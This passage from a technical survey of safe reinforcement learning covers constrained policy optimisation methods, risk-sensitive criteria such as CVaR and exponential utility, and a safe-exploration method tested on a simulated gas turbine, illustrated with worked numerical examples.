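where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. Take a trust region of δ = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 1. Then √0.02 is about 0.141, multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.14, and dividing by 0.0001 gives 1,400. The guarantee allows an expected cost of about 1,400 above the limit.

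If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so with these numbers the guarantee rules out no policy. To reduce the permitted excess to 1 with the same ε, the designer would have to shrink δ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the policy would hardly change between updates. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because ε also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, and a worst-case bound does not predict typical behaviour, but an engineer still could not use the bound to certify a machine.

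Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always keeps the policy within the limit, provided the starting policy meets it. The update adds the worst possible error to the surrogate cost before comparing it with the limit. They did not use it in practice because its steps become very small when the discount factor is close to 1.

Both guarantees assume that the agent knows the advantages and the current cost exactly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that CPO's bound omits the error from estimating these quantities from a finite number of episodes. CPO also approximates the return, cost and divergence, which adds more error. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and added this prediction to the cost.

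The tests of CPO used simulated robots. Some earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower zone, and others gathered apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in all the environments. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On the circle task, a four-legged robot stayed near its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run, and the cost then rose faster than the multiplier. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept point robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return. Fixed penalties did even worse on the four-legged robot's circle task. With a penalty of 1 the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

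These results did not carry over to harder tasks. In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym comparison, simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO. Achiam (2021) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and led to the work on PID control.

### Other ways to enforce the limit

Several later algorithms keep CPO's small steps but replace its expensive calculations. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, begins by asking which update would be best if the policy could be any function at all, not just one the network can represent. The answer has a simple form:

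π*(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp[(A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ]

The new policy π* favours actions whose reward advantage A exceeds their cost advantage weighted by the multiplier, and the constant τ sets the strength of this preference. FOCOPS then adjusts the network to match π* as closely as possible. This avoids the errors that CPO introduces through its linear and quadratic approximations and its approximate matrix inversion, but sampling error remains. FOCOPS updates the multiplier by nearly the usual integral rule, so the multiplier can still lag behind changes in cost.

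Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) does without a learned multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty that acts only when the policy's estimated expected cost exceeds the limit:

R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d)

In the two-action example with κ = 3, this objective rises by 8 per unit of p up to p = 1/4 and falls by 4 per unit beyond it. The maximum is therefore at 1/4, the constrained optimum. A fixed penalty on every unit of cost could not single out this point, but this penalty does because it has a kink exactly at the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer whenever κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which is 2 here. With κ = 1 the agent would always take the risky action. The designer does not know the optimal multiplier in advance, and setting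 κ very high also causes problems because the worst-case error from using the old policy's states grows in proportion to κ.

P3O penalizes the agent only after it crosses the limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) blame this abrupt change for unstable training near the boundary. Their algorithm, IP3O, replaces it with a smooth curve that gives a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off, so the agent gains little by going much further below. They state that IP3O still solves the original problem under Slater's condition if the penalty factor is at least the optimal multiplier. The two-action example suggests otherwise when the factor is larger than that multiplier. With a factor of 3 and the bonus capped at 1 before multiplication by that factor, the best p is about 0.15. The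 agent then has an expected cost of 0.6 and a reward of 3.2 instead of 4. IP3O is better understood as adding a safety margin at some loss of reward.

In *CRPO* (2020), the agent takes a step that reduces the cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise takes a step that raises the return. This is easy to implement, and there is no multiplier that could start at a bad value or adjust too slowly. In the two-action example, p would climb to about 1/4 and then hover there, repeatedly crossing the limit by a small amount.

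When an algorithm alternates between steps that raise return and steps that lower risk, each step can undo progress made by the previous one. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, look for a single step that does both. When the direction that raises return conflicts with the direction that lowers risk, their algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what remains. They prove that a small enough step in the combined direction both raises return and lowers risk, unless the two original directions are exactly opposed. The proof assumes that the agent knows both gradients exactly.

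However, this algorithm lowers a learned measure of future danger as far as it can, whereas a CMDP allows any expected cost up to a limit. In the two-action example, only p can change, so the direction that raises reward is exactly opposite to the one that lowers risk. The algorithm would then only reduce risk, and the agent would always choose the cautious action, with a reward of 2. That may suit an emergency brake, one of the tasks on which Hao and colleagues tested it, but not a task where the designer meant the agent to accept some risk in return for more reward.

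### Regret and violation during learning

Theorists judge a learner by what it loses over the whole of training. For K episodes with policies π₁ to π_K, they compute two totals:

Regret = Σₖ [R(π*) − R(πₖ)] and Violation = Σₖ [C(πₖ) − d]

Here π* is the best feasible policy. If a total grows in proportion to √K, its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The average over 10,000 episodes would be a tenth of the average over 100.

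The multiplier step implies a bound on violation. Each round raises λ by at least α(C(π) − d), so if λ starts at 0, the total violation so far is at most λ/α. In the run of the two-action example above, λ never exceeds 2.7 and α is 0.3, so the total never exceeds 9. But in this total, cautious rounds cancel unsafe ones. If we count only the rounds above the limit, the violation grows by 3 in every cycle of four rounds, without end. A learner may therefore keep returning to unsafe policies even when its total violation has a small bound.

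Tao Liu, Ruida Zhou and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2021 for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If the agent starts with a policy whose cost is known to be strictly below the limit, it can keep every policy it uses within the limit, with high probability, while its regret grows only about as fast as √K. If such a policy exists but is not known in advance, the agent can still keep the total violation below a constant that does not depend on K.

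The method for the first case is to be optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. Suppose the agent in the two-action example knows that the cautious action has zero cost and that the risky one has a cost of at most 10. It can then take the risky action a tenth of the time and be sure of staying within the limit. Once experience lowers the upper estimate to 5, the agent can take the risky action a fifth of the time, and this share approaches a quarter as the estimate approaches the true cost of 4. The known policy's cost must be strictly below the limit because the agent needs the unused budget to experiment. DOPE, the algorithm that Wachi and colleagues list as safe during training, relies on the same principle.

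These guarantees need a reliable upper estimate of the cost of everything the agent might do. Counting visits gives one when there are few states, but nobody has an equally reliable estimate for a large neural network. Assuming that a safe policy is already known is more realistic, since many plants and vehicles have a conventional controller. "No violation" here means that each policy's expected cost stays under the limit, though single episodes can still exceed it.

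### From the average to the single episode

Limits on individual episodes call for changing the problem the agent solves. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, as described earlier for almost-sure constraints, and penalizes the agent through the reward once the budget has run out. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Because the agent observes its remaining budget, a single policy can also work under several limits.

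However, the almost-sure guarantee applies to the solution, not to training. In the two-action example, an agent without prior knowledge would have to take the risky action at least once to discover the penalty.

Tangri and Calliess instead extend CPO to limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold ℓ. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ below ℓ and standard deviation σ:

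P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

To guarantee that the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 2 per cent, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below it. Canary estimates the mean and standard deviation from all the episodes in a batch, whereas a method that only counts violations has very few examples to learn from when violations are rare.

Tangri and Calliess trained each algorithm 30 times on each of three simulated tasks with the 2 per cent limit. Over the second half of training, Canary's average violation probability met the limit in all runs on one task and in 87 per cent of runs on each of the other two. CPO, with violations counted directly as the cost, met it in 7 per cent of runs on one task and in none on the others. However, on a task in which a four-legged robot runs with a limited battery, Canary's return was 81 and CPO's was 203. Canary's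 violation probability there was 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the limit, so part of the difference in return came from Canary being safer than the limit required.

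## How can an agent guard against rare or worst-case outcomes?

In constrained methods, the agent maximises its average return subject to a limit on a separate cost. A designer can also change the objective so that a policy with rare but terrible episodes scores worse than a steadier one. This needs no separate cost signal, but it works only if damage lowers the reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles. Gamble A pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Gamble B always pays 4. The common criteria value them as follows:

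| Criterion | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 4 | A |
| Worst outcome | −100 | 4 | B |
| 10 per cent quantile | 10 | 4 | A |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 0.45 | 4 | B |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | −1.25 | 4 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10 per cent | −45 | 4 | B |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Half of A's worst 10 per cent of outcomes are losses of 100 and half are gains of 10, so its CVaR at 10 per cent is −45.

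### The worst possible outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by the worst return it could produce, known as the minimax criterion. García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of two policies. The first has a mean return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while the second has 310 + 2γ for both. An agent that maximises the mean chooses the first policy, which gains 1 on average but risks a return 266 lower than the second policy's.

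Heger also adapted Q-learning to this criterion. *SQT* (2024) writes out the algorithm for costs. For returns, the update is

Q(s, a) ← min[ Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The rule has no learning rate and takes no averages. Every entry has to start high because the rule can only lower it. Suppose the entries for both gambles start at 20. One try of B lowers its entry to 4, and the first win on A lowers A's entry to 10. The agent then keeps choosing A until it loses, which takes 20 tries on average. A's entry then drops to −100, and the agent never chooses A again. The final policy is maximally cautious, but the agent learned of the worst case only by experiencing it.

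The criterion also ignores probability. If the robot vacuum cleaner can slip on any square, every route across the landing has some sequence of slips that ends on the stairs. All routes then have much the same worst outcome, whether the chance of a fall is one in two or one in a billion. Chris Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and random slips. According to García and Fernández, the algorithm was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good, and the agent did not reach the goal.

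Heger's own remedy was to ignore outcomes rarer than some chosen probability, which amounts to judging a policy by a quantile. This excludes far-fetched disasters, but also realistic ones. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the agent ignores the loss in gamble A and would choose A just as readily if the loss were a million.

Gaskett's remedy was a compromise between the best and the worst next action:

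Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ ( (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

García and Fernández print the rule without the final −Q(s, a), but the estimates need that term to settle at the right values. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) give a comparable rule that includes the term, and interpret the weight as the probability that an attacker takes control of the agent's next move.

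This interpretation also helps to explain why Gaskett's agent, with β at 0.5, was about as pessimistic as under Heger's algorithm, though it sometimes reached the goal. A β of 0.5 means assuming that an attacker controls half the moves on average, so the agent's chance of keeping control for ten moves in a row is about one in 1,000. Suppose the robot's best move from a square beside the stairs is worth −9 and its worst is worth −100. With β = 0.5, the square is worth −54.5, and the robot will avoid the whole edge. With β = 0.01, the square is worth −9.91.

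Klima and colleagues use the rule with small probabilities. The agent can prepare for an attack or a breakdown without experiencing one, because the formula already includes the possibility. The researchers prove that the estimates converge to the best values for the assumed probability of attack, and to the ordinary Q-values as that probability shrinks to zero. The designer has to know roughly how likely such events are and what form they take, and the agent still has to learn what the worst action leads to, unless someone tells it.

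### When the model may be wrong

The criteria so far deal with bad luck when the probabilities are fixed. An agent that plans with estimated probabilities also faces the danger that its estimates are wrong. The mean of gamble A is 10 − 110p, where p is the probability of the loss. A is better than B at p = 5 per cent but worse at 5.5 per cent. To be reasonably sure which gamble is better, with two standard errors between its estimate of p and the value at which A and B are equally good, an agent would need about 9,200 trials of A and would lose about 460 of them.

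A robust Markov decision process deals with this by replacing each set of estimated probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains every set of probabilities the designer considers plausible. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable model in the set. If the plausible values of p run from 3 to 7 per cent, A is worth 10 − 7.7 = 2.3 under the least favourable model, and the agent takes B. This is much milder than Heger's criterion because the agent still averages over chance outcomes within each model, so it would take A if it knew that p was 5 per cent.

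For longer tasks, the usual solution is the robust Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the probability distributions p in the uncertainty set for state s and action a. An algorithm can solve this equation in much the same way as the ordinary one, with an extra minimisation at each step.

The equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that an imagined opponent may choose the least favourable probabilities separately for every state and action. Suppose the whole landing slopes slightly, either left towards the staircase or right towards a glass cabinet. Under rectangularity, the opponent can tilt each square towards the closer hazard, so the robot prepares for a floor that cannot exist and acts more cautiously than it needs to. Without this assumption, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard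 in general.

The shape of the set of plausible models matters too. Most methods use a ball, meaning all distributions within a certain distance of a reference model. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a ball does not let the designer control exactly which alternatives count as plausible. If the reference model assumes a dry floor, the ball might include many floors that are slightly damp in odd places but leave out a freshly mopped one. With a finite list of models, the designer can include the mopped floor explicitly.

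Both kinds of set cover only what the designer thought to include. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) aims to avoid failures that nobody could have listed in advance. It defines an agent that considers a set of models of the whole world and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. A single parameter sets how many models the agent considers, and so how pessimistic it is. The agent is a theoretical ideal that a laboratory could not run on a robot.

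### Exponential utility

Between the mean and the worst case lies a family of criteria with an adjustable parameter β:

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return of an episode. For small β, this expands to

U = E[R] + (β/2) Var(R) + terms in β² and higher

A negative β therefore penalises variance, and a positive β rewards it. García and Fernández state the sign both ways in different places, but a negative β is the cautious choice when R is a return to be maximised.

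For gamble A, which has a variance of about 575, the first two terms with β = −0.01 give 4.5 − 2.9 = 1.6. The exact value is 0.45. The higher terms account for the difference, mainly because A's large deviation is a loss. As β becomes more negative, the value falls from the mean towards the worst outcome. It is 4.2 at β = −0.001, which still makes A the better choice, and −70 at β = −0.1. The designer has to choose β, and the right choice depends on the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β has to be divided by ten to leave the agent's choices unchanged.

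Exponential utility is closely related to the robust criterion. For negative β,

U = min [ E_q(R) + D(q‖p) / |β| ]

where p is the true distribution of outcomes, the minimum runs over all alternative distributions q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. An opponent may make the odds worse but has to pay for distorting them. With β = −0.01, the opponent's best move against gamble A is to raise the probability of the loss from 5 to 13.7 per cent. That lowers the mean to −5.0, and the payment adds back 5.5, which gives 0.45. An agent with this criterion therefore has some protection against errors in its model as well as against bad luck.

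Discounting causes a problem because a reward t steps from now counts for only γᵗ of its size, so the agent treats a gamble at that step as if β were βγᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and β = −0.01, an agent that meets the choice between A and B at the start takes B. If it meets the same choice after 180 steps, the effective β is about −0.0016 and it takes A. The best policy thus depends on the time as well as the state. This was one reason exponential utility was slow to enter reinforcement learning, where algorithms usually learn one action rule for each state. García and Fernández name Vivek Borkar's variant of Q-learning, from the early 2000s, as a notable exception.

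If the designer does not discount, β stays constant. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that maximise a risk-averse measure of their total reward over an unlimited time. The total must then remain finite, which usually means that every episode must eventually end.

Exponential utility can also express the aim of staying out of danger. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, start from a set of safe states that the designer supplies. Let d be the probability that the next state is safe, given the present state and action. The chance of surviving several steps is a product of such probabilities, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms:

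P(safe for n steps) = E[exp(ln d₀ + ln d₁ + … + ln dₙ₋₁)]

The expectation is over paths that stay within the safe states. The right-hand side has the form of an exponential utility, with ln d in place of the reward, so Lin and colleagues can adapt Q-learning to maximise the survival rate. They use two controllers. The emergency controller maximises survival against the worst action the regular controller might take, while the regular controller learns more slowly to do the task at low cost, given that the system stays safe. They prove that the learning converges and test it on a grid and a simulated car.

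The criterion makes periods of safety as long as possible, but they may still be too short. If an agent has a 0.999 chance of surviving each step, its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. Lin and colleagues also assume that some emergency policy meets the safety requirement, and the algorithm cannot produce one if none exists.

### Variance and bad surprises

A simpler way to discourage risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, as the economist Harry Markowitz did for investment portfolios in 1952. Any multiple above 0.0009 makes the agent prefer B to A.

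Variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones, so penalizing it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a third gamble pays 4 with probability 0.95 and 104 with probability 0.05. It never pays less than B and sometimes pays far more. Its mean is 9 and its variance is 475, so with a multiple of 0.02 its value is 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, and the agent prefers B. García and Fernández add that variance can understate risk when extreme losses are rare, and that finding the policy with the best mean minus variance is NP-hard in general.

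The Sharpe ratio used in finance, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation, has a similar flaw. A guaranteed payment has zero standard deviation, so its ratio is infinite however small the payment is. In a portfolio test that García and Fernández describe, an agent that maximised this ratio almost never bought the asset that could default.

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make a small change to Q-learning so that it treats good and bad surprises differently. In ordinary Q-learning, each correction to an estimate is proportional to the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. Their method first multiplies δ by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative. Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. When κ is above 0, negative errors move the estimate further than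 positive errors of the same size, so it settles below the mean. For gamble A it settles at 0.2 if κ is 0.3 and at −45 if κ is 0.9, and it approaches −100 as κ approaches 1. The agent needs no model and no extra state, and the usual convergence proofs still hold for tables of Q-values. But learning slows down as κ grows, and at κ = 0.9 the guaranteed rate of progress is a tenth of what it is at κ = 0, unless the designer increases the step size.

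Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial share price that tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. At each step the agent chose whether to hold the share or cash, and it paid a fee for buying in. As κ rose, the agent invested in fewer situations, down to only five at κ = 0.9. Under the pure worst-case criterion it never invested, because the price could always fall. In 10,000 simulations from a state in which a crash was likely, setting κ to 0.2 or 0.4 made large losses smaller than the risk-neutral agent's and hardly changed the distribution of gains. A variance penalty would have reduced the gains too.

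One drawback of building caution into the Q-values, raised by García and Fernández, is that the agent no longer has an estimate of what its actions are worth on average. A value of 0.2 for gamble A could describe a mildly unattractive gamble or a good one with a rare disaster.

### Danger that does not show in the return

All these criteria measure risk by the return, so they can fail completely when the reward does not reflect the danger. In the grid problem described earlier, from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005), neither variance nor the worst outcome identifies a policy that heads for the error states as risky. An agent that runs straight into an error state earns 0 nearly every time, so its return varies little. Its worst return is also no lower than a careful agent's, because even a careful agent may slip into an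 error state and earn 0.

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability ρ that an episode ends in an error state. The agent learns separate value tables for the expected return V and for ρ, and chooses actions by the weighted sum ξV − ρ. The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can find. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step until the risk from some starting square exceeds a chosen limit.

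With a limit of 13 per cent, the safest policy stayed within the limit from all 25 squares outside the error states, with an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest return had a value of 0.46 but broke the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that stayed within the limit from every square. This method is a chance constraint with an adjustable penalty.

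The same failure occurred in a second, more practical test, in which an agent controls the flow out of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The outflow should stay close to 0.8, and the tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 while the inflow varies at random. The reward depends only on how far the outflow is from 0.8. Geibel and Wysotzki tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule with values of κ across its whole range, and the agent always learned to hold the outflow at exactly 0.8. That policy earns the highest possible return every time, so there are no worse-than-expected outcomes for κ to magnify. But with an average inflow the level reaches 0.74 after four steps, and a slightly larger inflow takes it over the limit.

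With a separate estimate of ρ and a limit of 10 per cent, the agent varied the outflow to protect the tank. The sum of squared deviations from 0.8 over the 16 time steps averaged 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier mathematical optimisation method that fixed all the outflows in advance. The agent had the advantage of seeing the level as it went along. When it had to fix its actions in advance too, its total was 0.062, worse than the earlier method's.

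A designer could instead include a large penalty for overflow in the reward, so that the return reflects the risk. But the penalty is hard to choose, and Geibel and Wysotzki think it is inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake.

### The average of the worst cases

CVaR does not penalise good surprises, as variance does, and it accounts for the size of the worst losses, which a quantile ignores. It can apply to the return or to a separate cost, where the worst outcomes are the highest values. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) limits the CVaR of cost because a steady policy and one with occasional very high-cost episodes can have the same mean cost.

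CVaR is also a robust criterion, because the CVaR of the worst fraction α equals the lowest mean that an opponent can produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities, multiplying each by at most 1/α. For the worst 10 per cent, the opponent can raise the chance of the loss in gamble A from 5 to 50 per cent, which lowers the mean to −45.

To optimise CVaR, algorithms often use a formula by Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev:

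CVaR = max over w of { w − E[max(0, w − R)] / α }

The best w is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction, which is 10 for gamble A. The second term is the average shortfall below that boundary, 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, divided by 0.1, which gives 55. Subtracting this from w gives 10 − 55 = −45. A learning algorithm can adjust w and the policy together in small steps, as a Lagrangian method adjusts a multiplier.

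### Why few samples inform the tail

The main practical difficulty is that most episodes provide little information about the worst outcomes. Suppose an agent tries gamble A 100 times and averages the ten worst results. If k of those ten are losses, the estimate is 10 − 11k. The expected number of losses is five, which gives the correct value of −45, but three losses would give −23 and seven would give −67. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 24, ten times that of an estimate of the mean from the same 100 tries. With only 20 tries, there is a 36 per cent chance of seeing no losses, in which case gamble A looks better than B by every criterion.

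When an agent is trained to improve its worst 1 per cent of outcomes, nearly all the useful information comes from one episode in 100, and the agent learns nothing from improvements in the other 99. Designers who focus on rarer accidents therefore have less data to train the agent on.

Kim and Oh avoid sampling the tail, which they consider too expensive, by assuming that the total cost follows a bell curve. The CVaR then depends only on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which the agent can estimate from all its episodes:

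CVaR = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a fraction α of the area under the curve lies. For the worst 10 per cent, the CVaR is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Kim and Oh combined this formula with the small, bounded updates of Constrained Policy Optimization. In tests with simulated robots and a wheeled robot trained in simulation, their policies met all the CVaR limits and performed 1.93 times as well as those of other methods.

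The assumption can be badly wrong for accidents. Applied to the returns of gamble A, with the sign reversed, the formula gives −38 for the worst 10 per cent, but the true value is −45. For the worst 5 per cent, it gives −45, but the true value is −100. The error is largest when the risk is a single rare and severe event, which is often the kind that matters most.

### Learning the whole distribution

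Distributional methods make no assumption about the shape of the return distribution. For each state and action, the agent learns a set of numbers that describe the whole distribution, rather than a single Q-value. In quantile regression, each number θ estimates the return that a fraction τ of episodes fall below. The algorithm raises θ by a small step times τ when a new sample is above it, and lowers θ by the same step times 1 − τ when the sample is below it. These updates balance when a fraction τ of samples fall below θ.

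With 20 such estimates for gamble A, at 2.5 per cent, 7.5 per cent and so on, the lowest settles near −100 and the other 19 near 10. The average of all 20 is 4.5, which is the gamble's mean. The average of the lowest two is −45, which is the CVaR of the worst 10 per cent. The designer can apply several criteria to the same estimates.

In a longer task, each sample is the reward just received plus γ times one of the estimates for the next state. One fall down the stairs therefore changes the estimates for every square from which the robot might reach that point, even on routes where it has never fallen. This makes better use of rare events than averaging whole episodes does. But if the agent has never seen a fall, none of its 20 numbers will reflect one. Some work from 2025 uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extends the pattern of moderately bad outcomes to worse ones.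 This helps when disasters are larger versions of ordinary mishaps, but not in gamble A, where the loss can't be predicted from the wins.

In 2015, García and Fernández noted that a distributional algorithm for CVaR had been shown to work only on a very simple problem with 14 states. Researchers now use such methods to train simulated robots with continuous movements.

### Why CVaR clashes with step-by-step planning

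Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the best plan from today includes the best plan from tomorrow. This holds when the objective is the mean return, but not when it is CVaR. Suppose an agent first faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 and then chooses between gambles A and B. Its objective is to maximise the CVaR of its total return over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes.

At the start, the worst 10 per cent of episodes are those with the early loss. To improve them most, the agent should plan to take A after an early loss, because A has the higher mean (−200 + 4.5 is better than −200 + 4). But once the loss has occurred and the agent applies the same criterion to the rest of the episode, A is worth −45 and B is worth 4, so it takes B and abandons the plan that was best by its own criterion. If there is no early loss, the original plan permits either gamble, because even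 a loss of 100 would not put the episode among the worst 10 per cent.

One remedy is to apply CVaR afresh at every step. The agent then never contradicts its earlier plan, and it can use a recursive equation like the ordinary one. However, this changes what the agent maximises, and the caution accumulates. The imagined opponent may multiply an outcome's probability by ten at each step, so over ten steps it may make a sequence of events ten billion times as likely as it really is. The result no longer measures something a designer would want to know, such as how bad the worst 10 per cent of trips will be.

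The other remedy is to keep the original objective and add the total return or cost so far to the state. The agent can then tell whether it has already had the early loss, and one rule per state is enough again. Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this approach for limits on CVaR, and Sauté RL similarly adds the remaining budget to the state. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) note in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that, without such a memory, agents can in general optimise only the plain return and exponential utility step by step. Exponential utility works because past rewards only multiply the result by a constant, which does not affect the agent's choices.

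Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine the memory with a distributional method. Their agent, UCP, observes its running cost and learns the distribution of the cost still to come. It uses both to estimate the expected excess over a budget b, E[max(0, C − b)], where C is the total cost of the episode. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes this excess but not costs below the budget. The budget varies from episode to episode during training, so the designer can choose it afterwards without retraining the agent.

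Comparing UCP with a version that limited only the average cost shows how much the criterion matters. Both drove a simulated car towards goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 25, over 5,000 test episodes. The version with the average limit had a mean cost of 24.4, but it exceeded the budget in 36 per cent of episodes, and its cost in those episodes averaged 46. UCP exceeded the budget in 9 per cent of episodes, with an average cost of 31 when it did. UCP avoided most of the overruns, and its return was only about 2 per cent lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0.

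A version trained for that single budget exceeded it in only 0.7 per cent of episodes but earned a return of 30.1. An expected excess of exactly zero would rule out any overrun. However, the algorithm allows a small tolerance, because a limit of exactly zero makes the multiplier hard to adjust. It also relies on a learned estimate of the distribution, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires do not prove how close to zero the excess will come.

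## How can an industrial plant be explored without damaging it?

With most of the risk criteria above, the agent learns about a disaster by experiencing it. The operator of a gas turbine cannot accept that, because one disaster may wreck the machine. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens proposed a way to collect data from a plant without damaging it. Their agent checks each untried action in advance and relies on a trusted backup policy to return the plant to familiar conditions.

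### States that are already lost

The method starts from a threshold τ on the reward. A transition with a reward below τ is fatal, meaning that it can damage the plant. Hans and colleagues then sort states by what can still happen from them:

- Supercritical: no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- Critical: the agent can still avoid damage for certain, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
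- Safe: no available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.

A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is in a supercritical state, although it has not yet hit anything. An agent has to avoid supercritical states as well as fatal transitions, because once it is in a supercritical state, it can no longer prevent a fatal transition.

Safe exploration is possible only if a safe policy exists and exploration starts in a safe state. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states and returns the plant from any critical state to a safe one without damage.

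### A simulated turbine

Hans and colleagues tested the method on BurnSim, a simplified model of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high power the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, which runs from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the humming h. At each step the agent can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it or raise it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

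h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5) / 5)²

The first term of the reward represents power and the second penalises humming. The threshold τ is −1. Humming increases at every step while the fuel is above 0.5 and decreases while the fuel is below that level.

At fuel 0.95 and humming 3, the state's reward is about 3.3, far above the threshold, but the state is already supercritical. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from here, the fuel remains well above 0.5, so the humming rises to 5.4, 9.2 and 14.7, and the rewards are 2.15, −0.36 and −5.88. Any higher fuel level would make the humming worse, and the third reward would be below −4 whatever the agent did.

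### Checking the way back

The agent uses a safety function to recognise such states in time. This function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action in a given state and then followed the backup policy. If the estimate is below τ, the agent does not take the action.

Suppose the turbine starts at fuel 0.5 and humming 0.1, and the agent raises the fuel at every step. The backup policy lowers the fuel whenever it is above 0.4. The equations give these exact values for the later steps of the climb:

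| Fuel after the step | Humming | Immediate reward | Lowest reward, including the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | −0.23 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | −10.8 |

The immediate reward rises throughout the climb, so it does not indicate the danger. After the step to 0.90, recovery is no longer possible. A slower climb would not help, because the humming would have more time to build up.

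The agent does not have the equations, so it has to learn the safety function. Each time it tries an action and returns under the backup policy, it records the lowest reward on the way. To estimate this minimum for an untried action, it fits a quadratic surface in fuel and humming to nearby records. The fit normally uses the ten nearest records, according to Siemens' patent on the method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, filed in 2008 and granted in 2013.

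García and Fernández write that methods in which the agent calls on a teacher when it senses danger detect short-term risks but not long-term ones. They place the 2008 method in this group, but the criticism does not fit it well, because its safety function covers the whole way back to a safe state.

### The backup policy

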